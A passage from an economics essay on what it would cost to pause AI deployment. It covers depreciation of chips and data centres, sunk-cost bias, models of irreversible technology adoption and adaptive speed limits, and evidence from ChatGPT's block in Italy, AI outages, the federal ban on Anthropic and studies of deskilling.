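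These shares assume that an asset ages at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. The low replacement rates suggest that chips age much less from wear than from competition with newer chips, which continues during a pause unless the pause also stops chip development. If wear were the main cause, owners could switch their chips off for a year and have nearly the same chips afterwards.

AI models are the extreme case, because software does not wear out. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a model loses value only because rivals release better or cheaper ones. A training pause that bound every developer would largely stop this decline. Existing models would bring in revenue for longer, so their owners would have more to lose from a deployment pause ordered at the end of the training pause.

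Buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips. The study of the Jean Zay supercomputer assumes that cooling equipment lasts 20 years and the power supply 25. If companies spent 60% of their budgets on chips that lose 55% of their value a year and 40% on structures that lose 5%, structures would make up more than half of the remaining stock after three years. But many structures have other uses (for example, a grid connection can serve a factory), so s is higher for the part of the stock that lasts longest.

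Kshirsagar argues that short-lived chips can also create lasting dependence. Companies that spread the cost of chips over too many years can, in his account, underprice AI services for three to six years, while customers sign contracts and build their procedures around one supplier. By the time the full cost of replacing the chips appears in the accounts, those customers find it hard to leave. His argument concerns competition between suppliers, and it weakens if the chips do last six years. But cheap AI from any supplier would also encourage customers to convert their call centres, and those conversions would outlast the chips.

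### What companies do when they expect a pause

The model so far assumes that companies invest the same amount whatever they expect governments to do. Suppose a company can spend $25 million on an AI system that would save it $5.5 million a year for five years. The savings would total $27.5 million, which is $2.5 million more than the system costs (ignoring interest). A pause that removed one of the five years would turn that profit into a loss of $3 million. The company should not invest if it thinks such a pause is more than about 45% likely.

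A warning of a pause discourages marginal projects first, and it doesn't have to discourage many. In the model with 25% depreciation, reducing yearly investment from 100 units to 80 is enough to keep K from ever passing the original threshold of 320. A government can therefore lower the cost of a pause in advance by persuading companies to expect one.

Studies of other industries support the general idea. Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, found that American companies invested less when uncertainty about government policy was high, and that the drop was larger where investments were harder to reverse. This evidence is indirect because their measure covers policy uncertainty in general, not the threat of a specific ban.

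The effect should be weak for projects that pay for themselves quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the payback period of a new data centre at only a few quarters. An owner who expects to recover the money that fast has little to fear from a pause three years away. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Kshirsagar's citation of the consultancy Bain, which estimates that by 2030 AI companies will be $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need. If Bain is closer to the truth, many projects have thin margins and a credible warning would stop more of them.

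Companies also have to believe the warning. After six years of normal investment, K is 329 and a pause costs $102 billion to prevent $100 billion of harm, so a government that weighs costs and benefits will not order it. A company that expects its competitors to keep building can therefore expect no pause and build too. If every company expects the others to hold back, K stays below the threshold and the threat of a pause remains credible. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described the same problem with houses on a flood plain. A government may announce that it will not build flood defences there, but people will build houses anyway if they expect it to relent once enough are standing.

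Expected compensation weakens a warning in a similar way. *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations* (Sen and von Schickfus, 2020) studied German plans to close power stations that burn lignite, a dirty type of coal. The owners' share prices fell only after it became doubtful that European Union rules would let the government compensate the companies. Until then, investors seem to have assumed that taxpayers would cover the loss. AI companies that expected the same would have little reason to build less.

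Advance warning of a moratorium can speed up building. If New York's courts recognise that developers have a vested right to finish projects already begun, developers in the next state to discuss a moratorium will have a reason to start building before the law passes. A moratorium that takes effect as soon as it is announced, or that covers everything begun after a stated date, avoids this but gives companies no time to adjust.

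### Do decision-makers fall for the sunk cost fallacy?

The calculations so far assume that governments ignore past spending on capital. If they don't, a pause becomes harder to order than the formula implies. Suppose that each unit of capital cost $1 billion and that officials treat 5% of all past spending as a further loss from pausing. This perceived loss never shrinks, because total past spending doesn't fall when capital depreciates. With 25% depreciation, officials would reject the pause in year four instead of year six. With 40% depreciation, they would reject it in year five, although a correct calculation would favour it in every year.

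Psychologists have studied this error since the 1970s. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play executives dividing a company's research money between two divisions. Some chose which division to fund first, and others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them how the funded division had performed and gave them another $20 million to divide. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million. The other groups gave the previously funded division between $8 million and $9.5 million on average. Staw concluded that people were trying to justify their earlier decision, a pattern now known as escalation of commitment.

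Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a better and cheaper one. Even so, 85% said they would spend the remaining money to finish. When the question mentioned no earlier spending, only 17% would put $1 million into such a plane. The two versions differed in more than the sunk cost, because the first plane was also nearly finished. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied spending and closeness to completion separately and found that closeness to completion mattered much more. If that holds for AI, half-built data centres may be harder to abandon than their cost alone would suggest, while this bias would do less to keep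 a finished one in use.

Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment in which a university theatre gave discounts to randomly chosen buyers of season tickets. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, about 4.1 against 3.3, but the groups did not clearly differ in the second half. Gourville and Soman (1998) later called this fading "payment depreciation". If the influence of old spending also fades for officials, the 5% in the example above should apply mainly to the last few years of investment, and the distortion would be smaller.

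Replications have had mixed results. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated a simpler test with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Participants imagined holding a ticket to a football match on a freezing day, and they were more inclined to go if they had paid for it than if it had been free. The effect was real but small, at roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Studies with real stakes have often found less. Friedman and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, paid people to play a treasure-hunting game and saw only small and erratic effects. In Zambia, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold households water disinfectant and gave some of them a surprise discount after they had agreed to a price. Households that paid more were no more likely to use it, as they reported in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*

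Politicians may be more prone to the error than most people. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The politicians were more likely than the citizens to continue with a failing course after money had been spent on it. The problems were hypothetical, and a real decision would pass through advisers, auditors and an opposition with reason to point out waste.

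Some behaviour that looks like the sunk cost fallacy is sensible. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that abandoning projects can damage a reputation for finishing them, which makes partners less willing to cooperate next time. A government that has promised investors stable rules faces similar damage to its reputation if it pauses AI deployment, and should take this into account when deciding whether to pause.

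The experiments fit some AI decisions much better than others. Staw's students increased their commitment when they had made the first choice themselves, but private companies have paid for most AI data centres, so a regulator who halts them is mostly writing off investments that other people chose to make. The students' position was closer to that of a minister who granted a data centre large tax breaks, a military service that rebuilt its planning around one model, or the chief executive who closed the call centre. A new minister or chief executive would have less to justify.

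## Should society adopt slowly while it can still turn back?

The threshold K* shows when a pause has become too expensive to order, but not whether companies should have built so much so soon. If people can foresee that a technology will be hard to leave, they can allow for that before they adopt it. Adopting slowly then has an option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. However, society goes without some of the technology's benefits in the meantime.

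### A model in which some users cannot go back

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Nobody knows whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.

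If a disaster strikes, every sector using the new technology starts to suffer damage. Each would do better to return to the old technology, but with probability η it can never do so. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

Before a disaster, a sector should use the new technology if:

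N − O > μ × λ × η × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × N / (ρ − g_N)]

N and O are what the sector would produce in a year with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the yearly gain from adopting. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, and λ is its chance of arriving in a given year if it is. Multiplied by η, they give the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is what being stuck would cost. Its first part is the old technology's output, which the sector can no longer return to, and its second is the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. Here δ is damage as a multiple of that output, ρ is the yearly rate at which society discounts the future, and g_O and g_N are the two technologies' growth rates. (The full condition also allows the new technology to suit some sectors better than others.)

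In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the technologies start out equally productive, but the old one grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. The discount rate is 4%, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, λ is 5% and η is 0.5. Damage ranges evenly across sectors from one to five times output.

In year 30, a sector that would produce $100 billion with the old technology would produce $119.7 billion with the new one, a gain of $19.7 billion a year. After thirty years without a disaster, μ has fallen to 5.3%, so the chance of getting stuck that year is about 0.13%. If damage would be twice output, being stuck would cost $13.6 trillion in present value, because the damage never ends and keeps growing. The expected loss is then $17.9 billion a year, which is less than the gain, so the sector should adopt. If damage would be three times output, the expected loss rises to $29.2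 billion and the sector should wait.

Applying the condition to every sector gives the share that should be using the new technology:

| Case | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example (η = 0.5) | 3% | 29% | 78% |
| Getting stuck is more likely (η = 0.8) | 0% | 13% | 43% |
| The new technology grows by 3.8% a year | 5% | 14% | 30% |

In the original example, no sector should adopt for the first 18 years, and all should have adopted by about year 43. Raising η to 0.8 more than halves adoption in year 30, although the technology is no more dangerous. Foreseeable lock-in is therefore a reason to adopt more slowly. Once companies have invested, lock-in has the opposite effect, because the cost of going back counts against a pause.

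### How much depends on the assumptions

Faster growth in a technology can justify slower adoption. In the table, adoption of the faster-growing technology is slightly ahead in year 20 but far behind by year 30. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. First, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes it worse to be stuck with it. Second, when future output grows almost as fast as society discounts it, most of the technology's value lies far ahead, so a few years' delay loses little of it.

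This result is sensitive to the discount rate. At a 4% discount rate, endless damage that starts at $1 billion a year has a present value of $71 billion if it grows by 2.6% a year and $500 billion if it grows by 3.8%. At a 6% discount rate, the condition gives 88% adoption in year 30 for the slower-growing technology and 100% for the faster one, so the paradox has disappeared by then.

The assumption that stuck sectors stay stuck forever matters at least as much. Suppose they could get out after five years, as a company might if it had to rebuild a workforce. With the original numbers, being stuck would then cost the sector whose damage is twice its output about $1.1 trillion instead of $13.6 trillion, and every sector should adopt by about year 13 instead of year 43. The case for adopting extremely slowly therefore depends on sectors being stuck permanently. The insurer that lost its call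 centre can still go back, though doing so is expensive and takes months or years, and this justifies much less delay.

Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper has the same adoption condition and numerical example as the published article. The article states the growth paradox more narrowly, restricting it to cases where damage exceeds the new technology's output. In sectors with smaller damages, faster growth leads to more adoption, though a gradual start can still be best. The article also reverses an inequality in the condition for adoption to accelerate. The limit in that condition rises to infinity over time, so only the article's version fits the conclusion that adoption eventually speeds up.

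Neither version of the model is a timetable for AI adoption. The Census figure cited earlier, about a fifth of American businesses using AI, isn't directly comparable with the model's schedule, though it looks far ahead of it. Sectors in the model switch all their production to the new technology, and most of those businesses have not.

### Why companies adopt too early

A company makes the same calculation as society but counts only the damage it would bear itself. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, damage is a multiple of output and the company bears the square root of that multiple, so if total damage is four times output, the company bears two times output. Companies then adopt in 92% of sectors by year 30, while the best share for society is 29%.

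They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Such platforms would be among the first to adopt, though society would want them to be among the last.

A tax on use can correct this if the government sets a separate rate for each sector. The right tax equals the expected damage that the company ignores, so it rises with η, and companies that are more likely to get stuck pay more. A single rate for all sectors can slow adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. If the government cannot set separate rates, it can bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until some later date and leave the others free to choose. To do this, it has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, but not exactly how dangerous they are.

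Competition can add to the problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. When the market is large enough, the companies race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. The model is about development, but the insurer with faster rivals is under similar pressure to adopt.

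### If adoption itself makes it harder to go back

Acemoglu and Lensman keep η fixed, but if building makes stopping harder, η would rise as companies close their fallbacks and suppliers of the old technology go out of business. If η starts at 0.5 when no sector has adopted and rises steadily to 0.8 when all have, the best share of adoption is 21% in year 30 instead of 29%, and 48% in year 40 instead of 78%.

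Part of this reduction comes from an effect that no company has reason to consider. When one insurer stops hiring claims handlers, fewer people train for the job, and every other insurer will find it harder to rebuild a call centre. If each sector allowed for the higher η but ignored its own contribution to it, adoption in year 30 would be 24%. The remaining three percentage points of the reduction come from counting how adopters make it harder for one another to go back.

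The same reasoning favors keeping η low, since fallbacks make faster adoption safer. With η at 0.2, the best share in year 30 would be about 95%. A government that wants the benefits of AI early may therefore do better to pay for fallbacks than to slow everyone's adoption.

### Can people learn without using the technology?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, and they do so at the same rate whether every sector uses it or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption.

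Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that people may discover some harms only by using AI. Delay then postpones the discovery too. Gans's 2024 draft sets out a model with two periods. If AI is harmful, the probability of finding out in the first period equals x, the share of possible uses that society has adopted. If no harm appears, the probability that AI is harmful falls from μ to:

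μ × (1 − x) / [μ × (1 − x) + 1 − μ]

The models differ in whether learning about harm requires adoption. In Gans's model, if nobody adopts, x is zero and the belief stays at μ however long society waits. Replacing x with a fixed probability of discovery gives what Gans calls "lab learning", in which tests can reveal harm without anybody adopting. This is the two-period equivalent of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption.

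An example shows how much this changes. Suppose that full adoption brings benefits of $10 billion a year for two years and, if AI is harmful, damage of $40 billion a year. A regulator who thinks harm is 20% likely expects a net gain of $2 billion a year from adopting. A more pessimistic one, who puts the chance at 28%, expects a net loss of $1.2 billion. Laboratory tests, where they work at all, have an even chance of finding harm that exists. Ignoring interest, the best share of adoption in the first year is:

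| How people learn, and whether they can go back | Harm 20% likely | Harm 28% likely |
|---|---:|---:|
| They learn nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Through use, and they can go back | 100% | 100% |
| Through use, and they cannot go back | 67% | 43% |
| In the laboratory, and they can go back | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory, and they cannot go back | 0% | 0% |

(These shares come directly from the payoffs in Gans's draft, because two of the solutions printed there contain algebraic slips.)

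When adoption is reversible and only use reveals harm, even the pessimist should adopt everywhere. The pessimist expects a loss in the first year, but that year's use shows whether the technology is harmful, and society can drop it in the second year if it is. When adoption is irreversible, the optimist should adopt a third less, to limit the number of users who might get stuck with a harmful technology. The pessimist should still adopt in part, because without some use society would not find out whether it is safe. So irreversibility slows the optimist's adoption under either kind of learning, and on this point Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman.

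The case for wide adoption depends on discovery rising in step with use. If a trial covering 10% of uses had an 80% chance of revealing harm, it would be worth $4.7 billion to the pessimist when adoption is irreversible. Adopting in 43% of uses under the original assumption is worth only $0.3 billion. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors may be worthwhile if it helps people learn. Where small trials are informative, the need to learn through use supports trials rather than rapid adoption everywhere.

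Gans expects testing before release to work for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave in much the same way outside the laboratory, but to work less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. A test might show that language models make schoolwork harder to assess, for example, but not how teaching adapts over the following decade. A new social media algorithm might look harmless until millions of people use it. But some harms take time to appear. If a generation of junior employees fails to learn a skill, the loss may become visible only when their seniors retire, and adopting faster would affect more people without revealing the loss much sooner.

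### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period, and people learn from both the scale reached and the passage of time. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because it bears only part of the harm or collects an outsized share of the gains. Scaling up is irreversible, so the level of use can never fall.

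They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on the level of use that the regulator reconsiders in each period. For example, a regulator might let 10% of hospitals use an AI system for emergency admissions in the first year, then raise the cap to 25% in the second year if no serious failures appear, or leave it at 10% if they do. A company may expand use as fast as it likes up to the cap.

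Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the regulator is unsure what the company knows or how strongly it is biased towards risk, no policy has a better worst case than a cap with no penalty below it. A cap is enough because the company tends to go too fast. If it chooses to stay below the limit anyway, it probably has private information that its product is dangerous, and the more cautious regulator would also want it to go slowly. If it has learned that the product is safe, it can go up to the limit without penalty.

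The speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator will still want to apply it when the time comes. Other rules can fail this test in several ways. A company may change its pace to influence the next rule. The regulator may learn that something the old rule guarded against can no longer happen. Or the technology may have spread so far that enforcing the rule no longer seems worth it, as when a government that refused to build flood defences for houses on a flood plain relents once the houses are there.

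Under a speed limit, the government sets the cap in each period that looks best given how far use has already spread. The policy therefore doesn't depend on a threat to crack down later, when doing so might go against the government's own judgement. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that among policies with the best worst case, only this one is time-consistent.

This is an argument for early restraint in small steps rather than a plan to switch everything off later. Use can never fall in the model, so the strictest measure available is to stop it from rising, which corresponds to halting new uses. The proof also assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, so it does not cover the case where the industry gains enough influence to change them.

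The theorem also doesn't show where the limit should be, so a speed limit can be the right kind of policy and still be too strict. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

### Will richer societies be more willing to hold back?

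The arguments for caution so far suggest that restraint should come early. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes how growth could instead make restraint easier later. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption means less to them and they have more to lose if civilisation ends, so they should give up more consumption for safety. The risk of catastrophe could then rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

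In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a government chooses how much of the consumption that technology makes possible to give up for safety, by banning dangerous production methods or paying for protection. With their illustrative numbers, once safety spending has begun and if the value of the future is held constant, a society with twice the technology would consume only about 32% more. It would give up the rest of the possible consumption, and its yearly risk would be 13% lower. Acemoglu and Lensman's model can't produce this effect, because in it an extra dollar is worth the same to rich and poor.

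Speed can also reduce risk directly. If dangerous technologies already exist, a society that develops slowly is exposed to them for longer before it can afford or invent better protection. In the numerical example, jumping ahead ten years raises the probability of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

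The result changes if the danger comes from each new step rather than from living with what already exists. Going faster may then raise total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes both dangers in a model of companies building advanced AI. A pause removes the danger of new steps, but the danger from existing AI models continues, so the pause reduces total risk only if safety research is productive enough during that time. In Gan's scenario, pausing for the first year adds 0.018 to cumulative risk during the pause and reduces later risk by about 0.89. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match a forecasting group's judgement, so the size of the benefit is an assumption. Waiting adds little risk because the pause comes early, when the AI models are still relatively safe.

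Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result depends on demanding assumptions. The government must weigh consumption against safety correctly for everyone, and be able to reduce danger without making people poorer than before. The value of extra consumption must also fall fast enough as people get richer. The result applies when all technologies speed up together, so it does not show that speeding up AI alone would be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or overturn the benefit of growth. They also stress that they are not arguing against regulating dangerous uses, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

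Carl Shulman criticised an earlier draft for treating existential risk policy as a single decision by the whole world, according to the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Competing governments may spend far less on safety than their citizens would jointly choose. Growiec and Prettner add that the turn towards safety may never come if advanced AI systems acquire fixed values before people recognise the danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that models in which the preference for safety grows are consistent with the data, but treats this as a reason to give safety more weight relative to faster growth.

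Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also leaves out lock-in. Its government can change safety policy at any moment, and the best policy does not depend on what companies built earlier. The model therefore shows how society becomes willing to give up more for restraint, but not how much more it would have to give up as lock-in grows.

Suppose output grows by 4% a year and the share of it that would stop in a pause rises from 2% to 10% over ten years. Output is then 1.48 times as large, so a pause costs about 7.4 times as much as before. Under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, people's willingness to pay for the same reduction in risk grows only by a factor of 1.8, so a pause is much harder to justify. If the dependent share then stays at 10% for another ten years, the cost of a pause grows by a factor of 1.48 while willingness to pay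 grows by another factor of 1.8, and a pause slowly becomes easier to justify again. On these numbers, rising wealth is least likely to make a pause affordable when dependence on AI is growing fastest.

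## What happens when AI already in use is switched off?

The amount of output lost to a pause in the last example was an assumption. Real interruptions give some evidence of what people lose when AI becomes unavailable and how they cope. Most have been short or affected only one supplier, so they were much milder than a general deployment pause would be.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that its maker, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train it. Access returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

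Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Austrian and French users, in a sample of more than 8,000 people. About 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation published a software release (a finished version for others to download) on a typical day. In the first two business days of the block, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, among Italians relative to the others. Over the next three business days, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

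Meanwhile, Italians looked for ways around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day. Use of hard-to-detect connections to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about a tenth over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers lost time setting up these workarounds and then carried on using ChatGPT. If so, their recovery is not evidence that they could manage without it.

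The 50% figure has not held up well. Broader measures of activity in the same study did not change significantly, and neither did releases by users with no listed organisation. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the study with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They found no overall fall in output over the first four working days, but a user's chance of resolving a reported bug or request on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%.

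Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days after ChatGPT was switched off, and project owners accepted more of their code. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down with wrong answers or simply distracting them.

In a student thesis, Wiedmann compared Italy with Germany and found that users affiliated with organisations recorded 12% more GitHub activity after the block. Wiedmann took this as a sign of lower efficiency, and also found 8.9% more coding errors on business days. Activity is an ambiguous measure, because a programmer who needs three attempts to fix a bug records more activity than one who needs only one.

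The block was also a weak test of dependence. ChatGPT was only about four months old, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. *Beyond Code* (2025) argues that a few days is too short, because software development runs through cycles of design, coding and testing. By the end of 2024, AI helped write about 30% of the functions (small units of code) that American developers contributed, according to an estimate in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). By then, the same block would have interrupted much more work.

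### Outages in 2025 and 2026

AI services fail often enough for economists to study the failures. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, catalogued 709 disruptions at 17 AI companies between January 2025 and October 2026. All of them affected software developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, with an average of just over three and a half hours. At least one of the companies was having such a disruption about 14% of the time.

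Wu used the outages to study people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a blockchain whose public ledger records both the release of a new program and the trades that existing programs make. After an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program changed as follows:

| Day | Releases relative to normal | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
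| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Wu attributes the second dip to the time it takes to write and test a program. An outage during final testing delays that day's release, while an outage during writing delays a release planned for a day or two later. The rebound on day three made up for about a quarter of the earlier shortfall. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, with an interval from 31% below to almost no change.

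Programs already in operation kept running during outages and made 99% of their usual number of arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences between markets. These programs act in milliseconds, and a call to a language model takes seconds, so they cannot call one before each trade. But liquidations, in which programs seize the collateral of borrowers who have fallen below a safety limit, ran at roughly a quarter to a half of their usual rate. Wu leaves this drop unexplained, since liquidations depend on price movements and the drop did not consistently begin and end with the outages.

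Software that AI helped to write can therefore keep earning money when AI is off, so its s in the pause-cost formula is close to m. The hypothetical insurer's service, however, would stop within minutes because its AI answers live calls. Even the trading programs would lose value in a long pause, because their operators have to keep adapting them to new markets and competitors.

The ledger does not record which operators use AI, or whether they switch to another supplier during an outage. Switching may not always help. Where AI companies gave a cause for a disruption, 27% of the cases began with a cloud provider, and a failure there can affect several AI services at once. (The companies gave no cause in 95% of their reports.)

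An eight-hour outage also lets people postpone work in a way that a year's pause would not. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without language models for four working days. Some put tasks off until the study ended. Others worked overtime, asked other people for help, or accepted lower standards, such as unpolished English in an email to a professor.

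The study had no comparison group, and it probably missed the people who would have been most affected by losing AI. One participant would have refused to take part if a programming assignment had fallen in those four days.

### Withdrawn models and a banned supplier

AI companies sometimes withdraw models by choice. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying customers within days after complaints. The complaints are evidence that people disliked the change, but not that their work suffered.

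In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the US government imposed export controls ordering it to limit foreign access (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, and the version in Defense One). The government had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, less than three weeks later. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (ABC News, 2026) linked them to cybersecurity concerns. Nobody seems to have published a measure of what customers lost, and customers could still use other models.

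The federal ban on Anthropic has lasted longer and produced better evidence. Trump issued the order on 27 February 2026, during a dispute over a military contract worth up to $200 million, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to change providers. That deadline ran out in late August.

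The Pentagon reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the Iran war after the order (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). In mid-March, its chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other products (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). On 10 September, two weeks after the six months had run out, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

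The August court ruling against the ban did not stop the move. Michael explained that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and that another court was still considering the second designation.

Only part of the delay reflects dependence on AI. According to Scientific American, staff had to remove each connection to Claude separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. But operators had also learned to recognise Claude's mistakes, and had to learn those of its replacements.

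Private companies that needed fewer approvals reacted faster. Within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

It is less clear how much the Pentagon lost by the change. Michael said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but Michael had an obvious interest in presenting the move as a success. Another official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes at home with Claude took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of AI agents and email integration on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of losing Claude.

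Michael also called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. Having several suppliers should make it easier to remove one of them next time, but it doesn't make a general pause any easier. Dependence on AI as a whole may have grown during the move. One official had told staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in.

### Does using AI erode skills?

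In all these cases, people could wait for AI to return or switch to another model. In a long pause covering all models, they would have to do the work themselves, so it matters whether they still know how.

The best-known study of this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) covered four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

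Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, because the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, though the effect could still be fairly small. The patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods, and the study had no comparison group of centres that had never introduced AI.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have paid less attention rather than lost skill. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that reliance on AI could make doctors less motivated and focused when working without it. Attention might recover quickly once doctors knew the AI was gone, whereas lost skill would take practice to regain. The study cannot separate the two explanations, because the doctors kept using AI on other days.

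Research on pilots suggests some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with the automation switched off. Their manual control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next. An employee who has let AI plan a task may likewise find the planning harder to resume than the individual steps.

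Using AI can also leave people better at working without it. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) on customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. The agents kept their faster pace when the assistant went down, apparently because they had learned better routines from it. That kind of learning would make it easier for an employer like the insurer to fall back on its agents, provided they still worked there.

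The evidence of harm is stronger for people who use AI while they are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Access to an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%. In a later exam without it, those students scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. Students who used a version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this drop.

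In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one.

Because these experiments assigned participants at random, they are stronger evidence than the colonoscopy study that AI caused the difference. But they cover only a short period, and they measure skills that people failed to acquire rather than skills they lost. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and had little wish to learn. Oh and colleagues still caution against treating the gaps they observed as loss of skill. They think people had reorganised their work around the expectation of instant help.

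### How a fallback disappears and how fast it can return

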